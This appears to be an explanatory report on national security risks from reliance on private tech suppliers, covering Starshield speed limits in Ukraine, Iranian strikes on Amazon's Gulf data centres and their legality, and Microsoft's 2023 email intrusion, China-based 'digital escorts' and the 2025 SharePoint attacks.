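In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Musk called the report false, and in March he promised never to turn off Ukraine's terminals. Even an unspoken threat could have given the negotiators leverage, because Ukraine had no other network of comparable size.

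### Registering terminals, 2026

Russian troops had also been using Starlink. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2024 that the troops obtained terminals through intermediaries in Arab and neighbouring countries. By early 2026 Russian forces were fitting terminals to large numbers of drones, which they could then steer to targets hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

Ukraine's defence ministry asked Musk for help. Within a week, terminals in Ukraine stopped working above 72 km/h, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Starlink* (2026). The limit blocked Russian drones but also applied to Ukrainian ones. In February, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced whitelists so that only registered terminals would connect. Serhii Sternenko, an activist with a role at the defence ministry, said that terminals used on the move also had to be on a special list tied to Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

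The whitelists seem to have worked. Beskrestnov said they disrupted Russian coordination and affected attacks on parts of the front. Russian units hurried to bring in terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites, which need dishes 60 to 120 cm across. But registration also made Ukraine more vulnerable, because its moving military terminals now formed a distinct group that outsiders could limit separately.

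### The speed limits of October and November 2026

Starshield has hundreds of its own satellites, though the exact number is secret. It also sends encrypted traffic over the much larger Starlink network, and some government users connect through modified Starlink dishes, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu" Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. This overlap makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether SpaceX or the US government controls a given connection.

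On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection when moving faster than about 160 km/h. Nobody had warned the Ukrainian army. Some units cancelled missions and lost drones worth millions of dollars in total. Ukraine's interceptor drones were affected most, because Russia's new jet-powered drones fly at roughly 330 to 600 km/h, according to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026). On 24 October the defence ministry announced that terminals were working above 400 km/h again, but the limit returned in November.

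The restriction had a small measurable effect on Ukraine's air defence, although one Ukrainian officer compared it to a nuclear attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calculated that Ukraine shot down about 74% of Russia's jet-powered drones between 14 and 24 October, compared with 77% before, according to Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026). A three-point drop over ten days might be partly due to chance. Ukraine could also use F-16 fighters to shoot down drones, though these cost more to operate and put pilots at risk. The interception rate does not measure the effect on Ukraine's own strikes, which may have been greater.

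SpaceX told Ukraine that the cause was a technical issue, but this is hard to believe. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said that specialists had tested terminals at 180 km/h inside the European Union without losing the connection. By 27 November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to a senior Ukrainian soldier quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. A technical fault would be unlikely to follow the boundary of that territory so closely.

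It is much less clear who gave the order. 444's *Reuters* (2026) reports that two American officials and one European official told Reuters it came from the White House. According to ČT24's *Zpomalit Ukrajině Starlink nařídil Musk, píše WSJ*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it himself, and that SpaceX later asked the White House to agree to a joint statement that they had coordinated. Musk said that only the US military and the president could limit Starshield. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump denied asking for any change.

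The two press accounts may both be partly right. One of the Journal's sources said Musk had spoken to administration officials before the limit took effect, so he might have acted on what he understood them to want. The Pentagon decided not to investigate, according to Kommersant's *SpaceX объяснила ограничение работы Starshield техническими проблемами*, though Democrats in Congress have called for an inquiry. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that by 2 December NATO still could not tell who was responsible.

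The timing of the November limit suggests political pressure. On 9 October American envoys rebuked Ukrainian negotiators over strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high energy prices. The limit began around the time of talks in Abu Dhabi between Russia, Ukraine and the US. But it would have been a poor way to stop the refinery strikes, because Beskrestnov said that the drones used for them fly at only 70 to 90 km/h and do not rely on Starlink over Russia. If the limit was meant as pressure, the pressure would have come from hurting Ukraine elsewhere.

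### SpaceX's case and its critics

Musk argues that Starlink is a commercial service "limited to civilian or defensive activities" and that attacking people with it would be inappropriate for a commercial company. In late October he accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service by using Starlink for lethal drone strikes, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Some reports described this as an admission that he had ordered the Starshield limit, but he maintained that he had restricted only Starlink.

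SpaceX has reasonable grounds for caution. A company that lets customers guide bombs over its network bears some moral responsibility for the results and gives Russia a stronger argument for attacking its satellites. Allowing only defensive uses would not protect SpaceX much, though, because a network that helps Ukraine shoot down drones also contributes to military action. Musk can also point to the February whitelists, which helped Ukraine and which SpaceX initiated or at least cooperated with.

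Ukrainian critics dispute Musk's facts. Sternenko said that after February no terminal in Ukraine would work on the move unless it was on the Starshield list, which leaves little room for using civilian terminals on drones. In The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), rocketry analyst Georgy Trishkin said that standard Starlink had already stopped working on drones above 160 km/h in 2025. Slower drones might still have used it, so Musk's claim is possible, but it does not explain why the faster military terminals failed.

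The broader criticism is that an army should not depend on decisions that one company can make without notice or explanation. Musk's own description of Ukraine's dependence on Starlink strongly supports this criticism. He wrote that the Ukrainian front would collapse immediately without the service, and added that this was "NOT a threat".

### Limits on satellite images

The US government can restrict satellite images as well as satellite links. American companies need a federal licence to photograph the Earth from space, and the government can limit what they collect or distribute on national security grounds. In March 2025, a week after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, the government suspended Ukraine's access to images from Maxar. Ukraine had been getting the images through a US government programme, so the government could close the accounts itself and Maxar had little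 say. Access was restored later that month.

During the 2026 war with Iran, the American imagery companies Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar's imagery business) restricted access to their images of the Gulf. The case for restrictions was stronger than in Ukraine because recent images could have shown Iran whether its drones had hit their targets, including Amazon's sites in Bahrain, and where to aim next. But the restrictions also made it harder for journalists and researchers to check either side's claims. The suspension in Ukraine withheld images from a country that was defending itself, and its timing suggests that Washington wanted concessions.

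### Europe's search for alternatives

European governments pay for much of Ukraine's Starlink service, but this has given them little control over it. After the October limit, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, asked Musk whether he was "playing politics" with his products and warned him that his European customers were watching.

Finding another supplier is difficult. Germany has paid for Ukraine to use OneWeb, a network of more than 600 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat, but it can replace only part of Starlink's capacity. In December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for its own network, IRIS², with about 290 planned satellites. Both networks would be easier to disable than Starlink because they have far fewer satellites. Ukraine is also developing satellites, and after the restrictions it tested its own guidance system. Drones that can find their targets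 without a satellite link may reduce Ukraine's dependence on Starlink sooner than a new constellation.

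## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. From the second day of the war, Iranian weapons hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. UNIDIR considers this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. In September Amazon gave up on recovering part of its customers' data.

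AWS divides its service into regions. The UAE and Bahrain are separate regions, each with three availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centres built to fail independently of the region's other zones. A customer that keeps copies of its systems in several zones should therefore be able to keep running if a fire or power cut disables one of them.

### The drone strikes of 1 and 2 March

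IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces Amazon's status posts, which give most of the timeline. At about 4:30 pm UAE time on 1 March, "objects" hit a data centre in the mec1-az2 zone and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. A later post puts the loss of power half an hour before the impact, so the times are approximate.

At 05:59 UTC on 2 March, Amazon began investigating new faults in the UAE, and it soon confirmed that a second zone, mec1-az3, had lost power. Errors in Bahrain had begun at 05:56, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Failures so close together in two countries suggest a coordinated wave of drones, though Amazon published the times of the faults, not the strikes.

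Amazon initially described a "localized power issue", without mentioning an attack, and referred 404 Media's questions about the outage to its status page. Early on 3 March UTC, it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there. It reported structural damage, water damage from firefighting and loss of power. Amazon did not name Iran in its post, but the IRGC claimed responsibility.

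UNIDIR dates the strikes to 1 March, while Hickey and colleagues date them to 2 March. Both are partly right, because the first strike in the UAE came on 1 March and the trouble in Bahrain began on the morning of 2 March, when it was still the evening of 1 March on the US west coast.

Iran probably hit Amazon's data centres deliberately. Stray drones would be unlikely to damage three of the company's facilities within a day, and Iran later struck Amazon's sites again. Early reports did not rule out an accident. ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) noted that stray weapons had landed in several Gulf cities.

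### The target lists and the attack on Stryker

On 10 March Tasnim, an Iranian news agency linked to the IRGC, published a list of American technology companies under the caption "Enemy's technological infrastructure: Iran's new goals in the region." The list included Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Oracle, according to CBS News' *Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East*. Hickey and colleagues describe a list of dozens of individual facilities, including data centres.

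Iran then broadened its threats. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* reports that on 31 March Iran declared 18 American companies to be legitimate military targets, including Apple, Meta, HP, Tesla, Boeing and several cloud and chip companies. Boeing is a large arms maker, but Apple and Tesla are known mainly for phones and cars, so the list seemed to extend beyond military suppliers.

Between the two threats, hackers attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, which acknowledged on 11 March that the attack had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. *Every Fortune 500 CEO's nightmare* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the security firm Flashpoint as saying that the attackers wiped devices remotely through Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that companies use to manage employees' computers and phones. Erasing devices is a normal function of Intune, so the attackers needed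 no malicious software. In the Viasat attack, by contrast, the intruders used the company's management system to deliver wiper malware.

The hacking group Handala claimed the attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks links Handala directly to Iran's intelligence ministry, but Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, called its ties to Iran "blurry". Neither CBS News nor Lichtenberg mentions military work as the reason for the attack. Krebs thought that Iran's many hacking groups were all "going for targets", which would be consistent with an opportunistic attack on a vulnerable American company.

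### Further damage in Bahrain

On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that "drone activity" had disrupted its Bahrain region, according to The Jerusalem Post. Amazon gave no details of the damage. On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. The Financial Times identified the company as Amazon, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*.

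Amazon was franker with its staff than with the public. According to an internal memo quoted in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026), one zone in each region was "hard down" and would stay so for an extended period, while other zones were "impaired but functioning". In the memo, Amazon told its teams to shrink their own services in both regions to the minimum needed to help customers leave. When Kantrowitz asked for comment, the company referred him to an earlier public statement.

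Later in April Bahrain lost a second zone, and the whole region became unavailable. Amazon has not published the date. The fire of 1 April is an obvious possible cause, but part of the region was still working on 3 April if Kantrowitz's memo was up to date that day.

The press also disagrees about where the UAE sites are. Kantrowitz places them in Dubai, while the Wall Street Journal places the damaged facility in Abu Dhabi. Amazon identifies the zones only by code in its public posts.

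### The missile strikes of July

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed. On 21 July the IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. Altawell (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the claim and that Amazon had not commented.

Within days, Bloomberg's journalists compared photographs released by the IRGC with images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme that remained available while American companies restricted their images of the Gulf. According to Clubic, the analyst Adam Farrar confirmed damage at two sites, Zallaq and Askar, but said the images did not show how extensive it was. Centrum.cz reports that satellite images confirmed the extent of the damage. Farrar's more cautious reading is preferable because he had examined the images and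 Sentinel-2's pictures are coarse.

Sources disagree about these dates too. ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts, lists strikes on Askar on 18 and 21 July and on Zallaq on 22 and 24 July. *Des images satellites semblent confirmer les affirmations de l'Iran* (2026), an article on a French technology site, puts the attacks at the beginning of July. ACLED's dates are more specific, and one of them matches the IRGC's announcement.

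Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company, owns the building at Askar and houses AWS equipment there. Iran therefore damaged a local company's property, whatever its intended target. By July, Amazon's Bahrain region had already been unavailable for about three months, so the missiles cannot have caused that outage, though they may have wrecked equipment from which Amazon still hoped to recover data.

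### The data that Amazon could not recover

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data or resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in mec1-az2 in the UAE. In a status update quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the company said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Amazon said it had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had not moved in time.

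Amazon was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3. In March it had described mec1-az1 as operating normally, so the region's condition had since worsened. Kantrowitz mentions multiple hits on the UAE sites, but Amazon has not explained what happened to mec1-az1.

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. Amazon has not said how many customers had not done so, or how much data those customers lost. It promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027.

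Amazon has confirmed the March drone strikes, that both regions lost normal service, and that data was permanently lost. It has not confirmed the IRGC's claim to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, and it declined to comment on the satellite evidence.

### Why redundancy failed

Amazon designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone. When mec1-az2 lost power on 1 March, S3 kept working normally, and customers who ran their applications in several zones avoided most of the disruption. After mec1-az3 also failed, customers could not reliably store or retrieve data.

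The disruption then spread to the zone that still had power, because many other AWS services depend on S3 and the database service DynamoDB, which were both failing. Existing machines in mec1-az1 kept running, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The control panel for managing accounts also broke down, and customers had trouble using the tools for moving to another region.

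Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones is down 1% of the time and that the failures are independent. These are not Amazon's real failure rates. The chance that exactly two zones are down is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, because there are three possible pairs. Adding the tiny chance that all three are down gives about a 0.03% chance that at least two are down at once, or less than three hours a year.

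If an attacker strikes all three zones and has a 50% chance of disabling each, there are eight equally likely outcomes. At least two zones are down in four of them, so the chance of losing two or more is 50%. Even with a 20% chance per zone, the attacker would disable two or more about 10% of the time.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of time and the second is a chance per attack, but they do show where the design is weak. Separate buildings with separate power supplies make it unlikely that ordinary faults will happen at the same time, but an attacker can deliberately cause failures in several buildings at once.

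A copy in a distant region would have been safer than one in another zone. The two Gulf regions were poor back-ups for each other, because Iran could reach both. Amazon urged customers to move to Europe, the United States or Asia Pacific, but some may not have been free to do so before the strikes. The UAE generally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep their data. After the strikes, it let some organisations move their data abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, which reprints the Wall Street Journal's article.

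### Effects on customers and on Amazon

The outages took down banking apps, financial technology platforms and corporate services in the region. Centrum.cz also mentions online shops and delivery services. None of these reports gives the number of people who could not pay or access their money, so the civilian harm is hard to measure. Large customers with copies abroad could switch to them, and Amazon said in March that many already had.

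Repairs went slowly. In September, the Journal counted more than 130 AWS services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each country.

On 30 April Amazon said that neither region could support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing in both, according to The Telegraph India. It expected repairs to take several months. Centrum.cz reports that Amazon had by then given customers $150 million in credits, which Amazon has not confirmed. Investors did not seem very alarmed. Amazon's shares fell 1.6% in early trading on 3 March, according to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*, and some of that fall may have had other causes.

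Amazon promised to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE, and in August it said it would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Microsoft made a similar announcement and is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. Both companies still want to be near the region's customers and investors.

The very large data centres that the Gulf states want for AI are in greater doubt. In 2025 the UAE announced a complex that would use 5 gigawatts. At the Journal's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $250 billion or more. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant, but had not signed a lease by September 2026. The UAE is considering spreading the facilities out, protecting them against drones and building some underground. Building underground would cost considerably more.

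These complexes are larger than the buildings Iran hit in March and hold far more expensive equipment. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." The Saudi plans suggest he overstated the effect, at least for ordinary cloud services.

### Shared use and the law of targeting

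Iran's legal case depends on how the data centres were being used. The law sets no minimum share of military use, so sites with mostly civilian users could still qualify as military objectives if American forces were using them to plan or carry out attacks. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified Additional Protocol I, the treaty that defines military objectives, but lawyers generally regard its definition as binding on all states.

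Iran argued that the US military had used the data centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Hickey and colleagues. Iran has published no evidence of this, and UNIDIR found no public information confirming or refuting the claim. Amazon's Pentagon contract shows that the company works for the US military, but not which data centres it uses for that work. The military role of the sites is therefore unproven, though the lack of public evidence could also be due to secrecy.

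The July strikes are harder to defend than those of March, because an attack's military advantage depends on the circumstances at the time. If the Bahrain region had been unable to run customers' applications since April, as Amazon said, Iran had little to gain by hitting the same equipment again. Iran might argue that other systems at the sites were still running, or that Amazon was about to restore its own systems, but it would need evidence for either claim.

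The same test applies to American and Israeli forces, which reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. Hickey and colleagues describe this as a response to the Gulf strikes, but retaliation does not make a data centre a military objective. Outsiders cannot judge whether the attack was lawful without knowing what the buildings were used for.

### Civilian outages and proportionality

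Even when a data centre is a military objective, the treaty forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects are excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a data centre runs a hospital's systems and patients are likely to die when it fails, those deaths count. It is much less clear that a day without a payment app counts, because the treaty does not mention lost income or inconvenience.

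Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object". UNIDIR raises the question because a data centre's contents might themselves be a military objective. If data is an object, destroying a bank's records counts as damage to civilian property; otherwise, only the consequences count, such as injuries or broken equipment. Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost some data permanently, so the answer could change how serious the strikes appear.

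The harm that Iran could foresee also matters. Amazon had publicly explained that its storage could survive the loss of one zone, so Iran could have expected limited civilian harm from hitting a single zone in March, but not from hitting two. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian harm that an attack would cause, because an attacker must take it into account, but this would also show a company's enemies which buildings matter most.

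### Countries that were not fighting, and the engineers

Even if a data centre is a military objective, the attacker may have no right to bomb the country it is in. The UN Charter generally forbids force on another state's territory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The older law of neutrality forbids warring states to fight on neutral territory, but it also obliges neutral states not to let either side use their territory as a base.

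Bahrain hosts the main American naval base in the region, and the UAE also hosts American forces. Iran can argue that both states therefore helped its enemies and lost the protection of neutrality. Lawyers disagree about how much help a state must give to lose that protection. Hosting an air base supports Iran's argument more strongly than hosting a commercial data centre, because the host government knows what the base is for but may not know what a foreign company's servers are processing.

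The host governments also have duties. UNIDIR points out that states must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attacks. Nobody has settled whether this obliges them to keep military and civilian data in separate buildings.

An attacker must not target the technicians who work in these data centres, because routine repairs are not direct participation in hostilities. But if the building is a military objective, the attacker may strike it while they are inside, provided that their expected deaths are not excessive. Technicians who returned to damaged sites in Bahrain therefore ran a real risk, even though they kept their legal protection. Amazon did not say whether the March strikes had injured any of its staff.

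UNIDIR expects that armed forces may soon need suppliers' engineers near the front to keep their systems running. Those engineers would be in greater danger than Amazon's technicians.

### Iran's reasons and the threat of November

Iran gave a military reason for the July strikes, as it had for those in March. It cited the US military's use of AI on Amazon's platform, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. Amazon does supply the Pentagon, so the accusation has some basis, but Iran has not connected it to the buildings it hit.

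Amazon's military work does not explain the choice of target very well. Microsoft, Google and Oracle share its Pentagon cloud contract, so the contract cannot explain why Iran began with Amazon. The IRGC's later target list went well beyond military suppliers. Iran also struck other economic targets in the Gulf, and the American companies there were valuable, close to Iran and hard to defend.

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, came close to stating an economic motive. In a CNN interview reported on 30 November, he said Iran would attack data centres that American companies were building in the region if the United States resumed military action. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. He predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929.

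IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century* reports that Rezaei named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack. His condition was also vague, because American forces were still occasionally striking Iranian targets in operations that Washington called limited or defensive.

Iran has shown that it can hit data centres in the Gulf, but the economic prediction in Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* is far-fetched. The article cites a forecast that the United States itself will account for about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. Losing the Gulf sites would cost their owners billions and might delay some AI projects, but most of the industry's computing power would be out of Iran's reach.

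The threat is also hard to reconcile with the law that Iran invoked in March, because an unfinished data centre supports no military operations. Iran could argue that the armed forces intend to use it later, but Rezaei spoke of American families' savings, and economic damage is not in itself a definite military advantage.

His remarks came nine months after the first strikes, so they do not prove what the IRGC wanted in March. They do make it more plausible that Iran would have attacked Amazon even if the company had never worked for the Pentagon. Amazon's military work was probably part of the reason for the strikes and certainly gave Iran a justification, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive.

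## Intrusions and foreign engineers in Microsoft's government cloud

Spies want a data centre to keep working so that customers go on storing messages and files there, whereas Iran attacked Amazon's data centres to stop them working. Microsoft supplies email and cloud computing to much of the American government. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read officials' emails. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, revealed that engineers in China had long helped to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The same month, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to enter government networks.

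### Why spies want a supplier's keys

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the supplier's identity system checks who the person is and issues a token, a short piece of data that works as a temporary pass. The system signs the token with a secret number called a signing key. The mail server checks the signature and, if it is valid, opens the mailbox without requiring the password again.

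Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore make tokens for every account it covers. A spy who steals the key may be able to read the mail of thousands of organisations, even after they change their passwords, whereas a stolen password gives access to only one mailbox, which the spy may lose when the owner changes the password.

### The 2023 intrusion

Most of what is publicly known about the intrusion comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the board, a panel of officials and private experts, in 2022. For the review, the board gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft and its main competitors.

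In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft and other investigators link the group to China. The group forged access tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process led to a major outage. Because of a separate flaw, Exchange Online also accepted consumer keys for company and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw let Storm-0558 open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

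The group used this power sparingly, perhaps to avoid detection. It entered the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations included the State Department, the Commerce Department, the House of Representatives, several British organisations and three think tanks. The individuals included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

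The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert its security team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later. It could not check what the hackers had done before then, because Microsoft had kept the detailed log only for customers who paid for it.

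Microsoft's warnings to individuals did not always work either, because some recipients took them for spam. Bacon thought his email looked fraudulent, so he changed his password without using the link. He learned that hackers had read his mail only when the FBI contacted him a month later.

Microsoft considered 46 explanations of how Storm-0558 got the key, and had confirmed none of them when the board finished its work. Its leading theory is that the group took the key during a 2021 intrusion, when it entered Microsoft's corporate network through the account of an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group took the key then. Until it knows how the theft happened, it cannot be sure that it has closed the route or that the group has no other keys.

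### What the review board found

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". If Microsoft had replaced its keys automatically, as it already did for business customers, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023.

Microsoft's competitors had stronger protections. Google records many of the tokens it issues, so a forged token would have no matching record. Amazon gives each customer's users their own keys and restricts what each signature can authorise, so a stolen key would give access to much less. The board seems to have learned about these protections mainly from the companies themselves, which had good reason to present them favourably. But each method the board recommended was already in use by at least one large supplier, so Microsoft could hardly argue that the methods were impractical.

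The board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November but did not correct the public account until March 2024. It called the errors "not material". The board reasonably disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would have underestimated their risk.

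### What Microsoft changed

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, fixed the flaw in Exchange and replaced its other signing keys. The hackers almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails, which suggests that their forged tokens had stopped working. Microsoft also stopped limiting detailed logs to customers who paid extra. In November it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme.

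Rob Joyce, the NSA official who had commented on the Viasat repairs, sat on the board. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its older systems, but he wrote in April 2024, too early to know whether the effort had worked. The board was more worried. In January 2024 Microsoft had disclosed that hackers the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence had read its corporate email. The company later said they had also reached some of its source code. The Trump administration has since disbanded the board, so it cannot check whether Microsoft followed its advice.

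### Digital escorts

Pentagon rules allow only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle the department's sensitive data, but Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers from many countries. For nearly a decade, it dealt with this conflict by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands into the Pentagon's systems for the foreign engineers. When something needed fixing, an engineer in China took on the job, met an escort in an online call and sent the commands to enter.

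The engineer never touched the system directly, but this protects the system only if the escort understands the commands, and ProPublica found that many escorts did not. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the escort job at $18 an hour. The job required a clearance, but technical skills were only preferred. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, who helped build the arrangement at Microsoft, said that escorts would have "no idea" if a program with a harmless name did something malicious.

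These systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are below classified but include material that directly supports military operations. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* describes the networks as classified. This is probably a mistake, because the Pentagon's IT agency said it used escorts in unclassified environments.

Microsoft responded that it trained the escorts, had an employee in the United States review requests and used automated checks to look for dangerous code. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice-president who helped develop the arrangement, considered the remaining risk minimal because the system also recorded everyone's actions. These records can help investigate sabotage but may not prevent it. One current escort was certain that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that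 would be before it did damage.

Microsoft also had a financial reason for the arrangement. According to Indy Crowley, who had negotiated with federal officials for the company, Pentagon staff suggested hiring Americans to do the work. He rejected this because it would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. Lower maintenance costs could justify some risk, but the Pentagon could judge whether they did only if it knew about the risk.

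Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement, but John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of it. The security plan that Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, does not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. But a former Insight Global contractor had complained to a Pentagon hotline in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed him, closed the case and passed the information to the agency's management.

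### The Pentagon's response

Within days of the first report, Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). In late August Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern". He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had hidden anything in the code. The letter was a mild penalty. According to ProPublica, the next step up, a "cure notice", could have led the department to cancel contracts.

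In September the Pentagon banned its cloud suppliers from using staff in China and told them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. In December Congress wrote a wider ban into law that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica describes the law as a ban on people based in those countries, which would bar an American working in Beijing but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* instead describes a ban on citizens of those countries, which would have the opposite effect in both cases.

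Engineers in other countries may still do this work. In July, Hegseth said that no foreign engineer should ever have access to Pentagon systems, but a month later his department said that escorted foreigners "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had also used a similar arrangement in its cloud for civilian agencies.

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China stole data or planted code through the escort system. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the NSA, said he would have loved such access as an intelligence officer, and Chinese engineers would find it hard to refuse a request from their country's security services. The lack of known damage is not very reassuring, because escorts who could not understand the commands were unlikely to notice an attack.

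The official inquiries may settle the question, but the Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked for an update on them in December 2025. Congress required another inquiry, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), which began in March.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Many organisations run SharePoint on their own servers instead of using Microsoft's cloud version. From about 7 July 2025 hackers tried to exploit flaws in these servers, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft identified two of the groups involved, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state hackers. It had moderate confidence that a third, Storm-2603, was based in China. On 18 July Storm-2603 began installing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

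The hackers also stole secret keys from the servers, so Microsoft told customers to replace their keys as well as install the security update. The cloud version of SharePoint did not have the flaws.

The best-known victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear weapons stockpile. A spokesman for its parent, the Energy Department, confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Bloomberg, cited by SC Media, reported that the hackers were not known to have obtained sensitive or classified information there. The attacks also affected the federal Education Department, Florida's tax department, Rhode Island's legislature and governments in Europe and the Middle East.

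The number of victims is uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) lists more than 400 organisations, including the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Health. But the Dutch security firm Eye Security scanned 23,000 servers and found more than 400 compromised systems, according to S&P Global. CPO Magazine reports that these belonged to at least 148 organisations. The committee may have mistaken servers for organisations, although it published its figure in October, and the number of victims could have grown by then.

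ProPublica has linked the attacks to Microsoft's use of support staff in China. The link is circumstantial, since hackers often find flaws in widely used software without inside help.

### The risk of depending on one supplier

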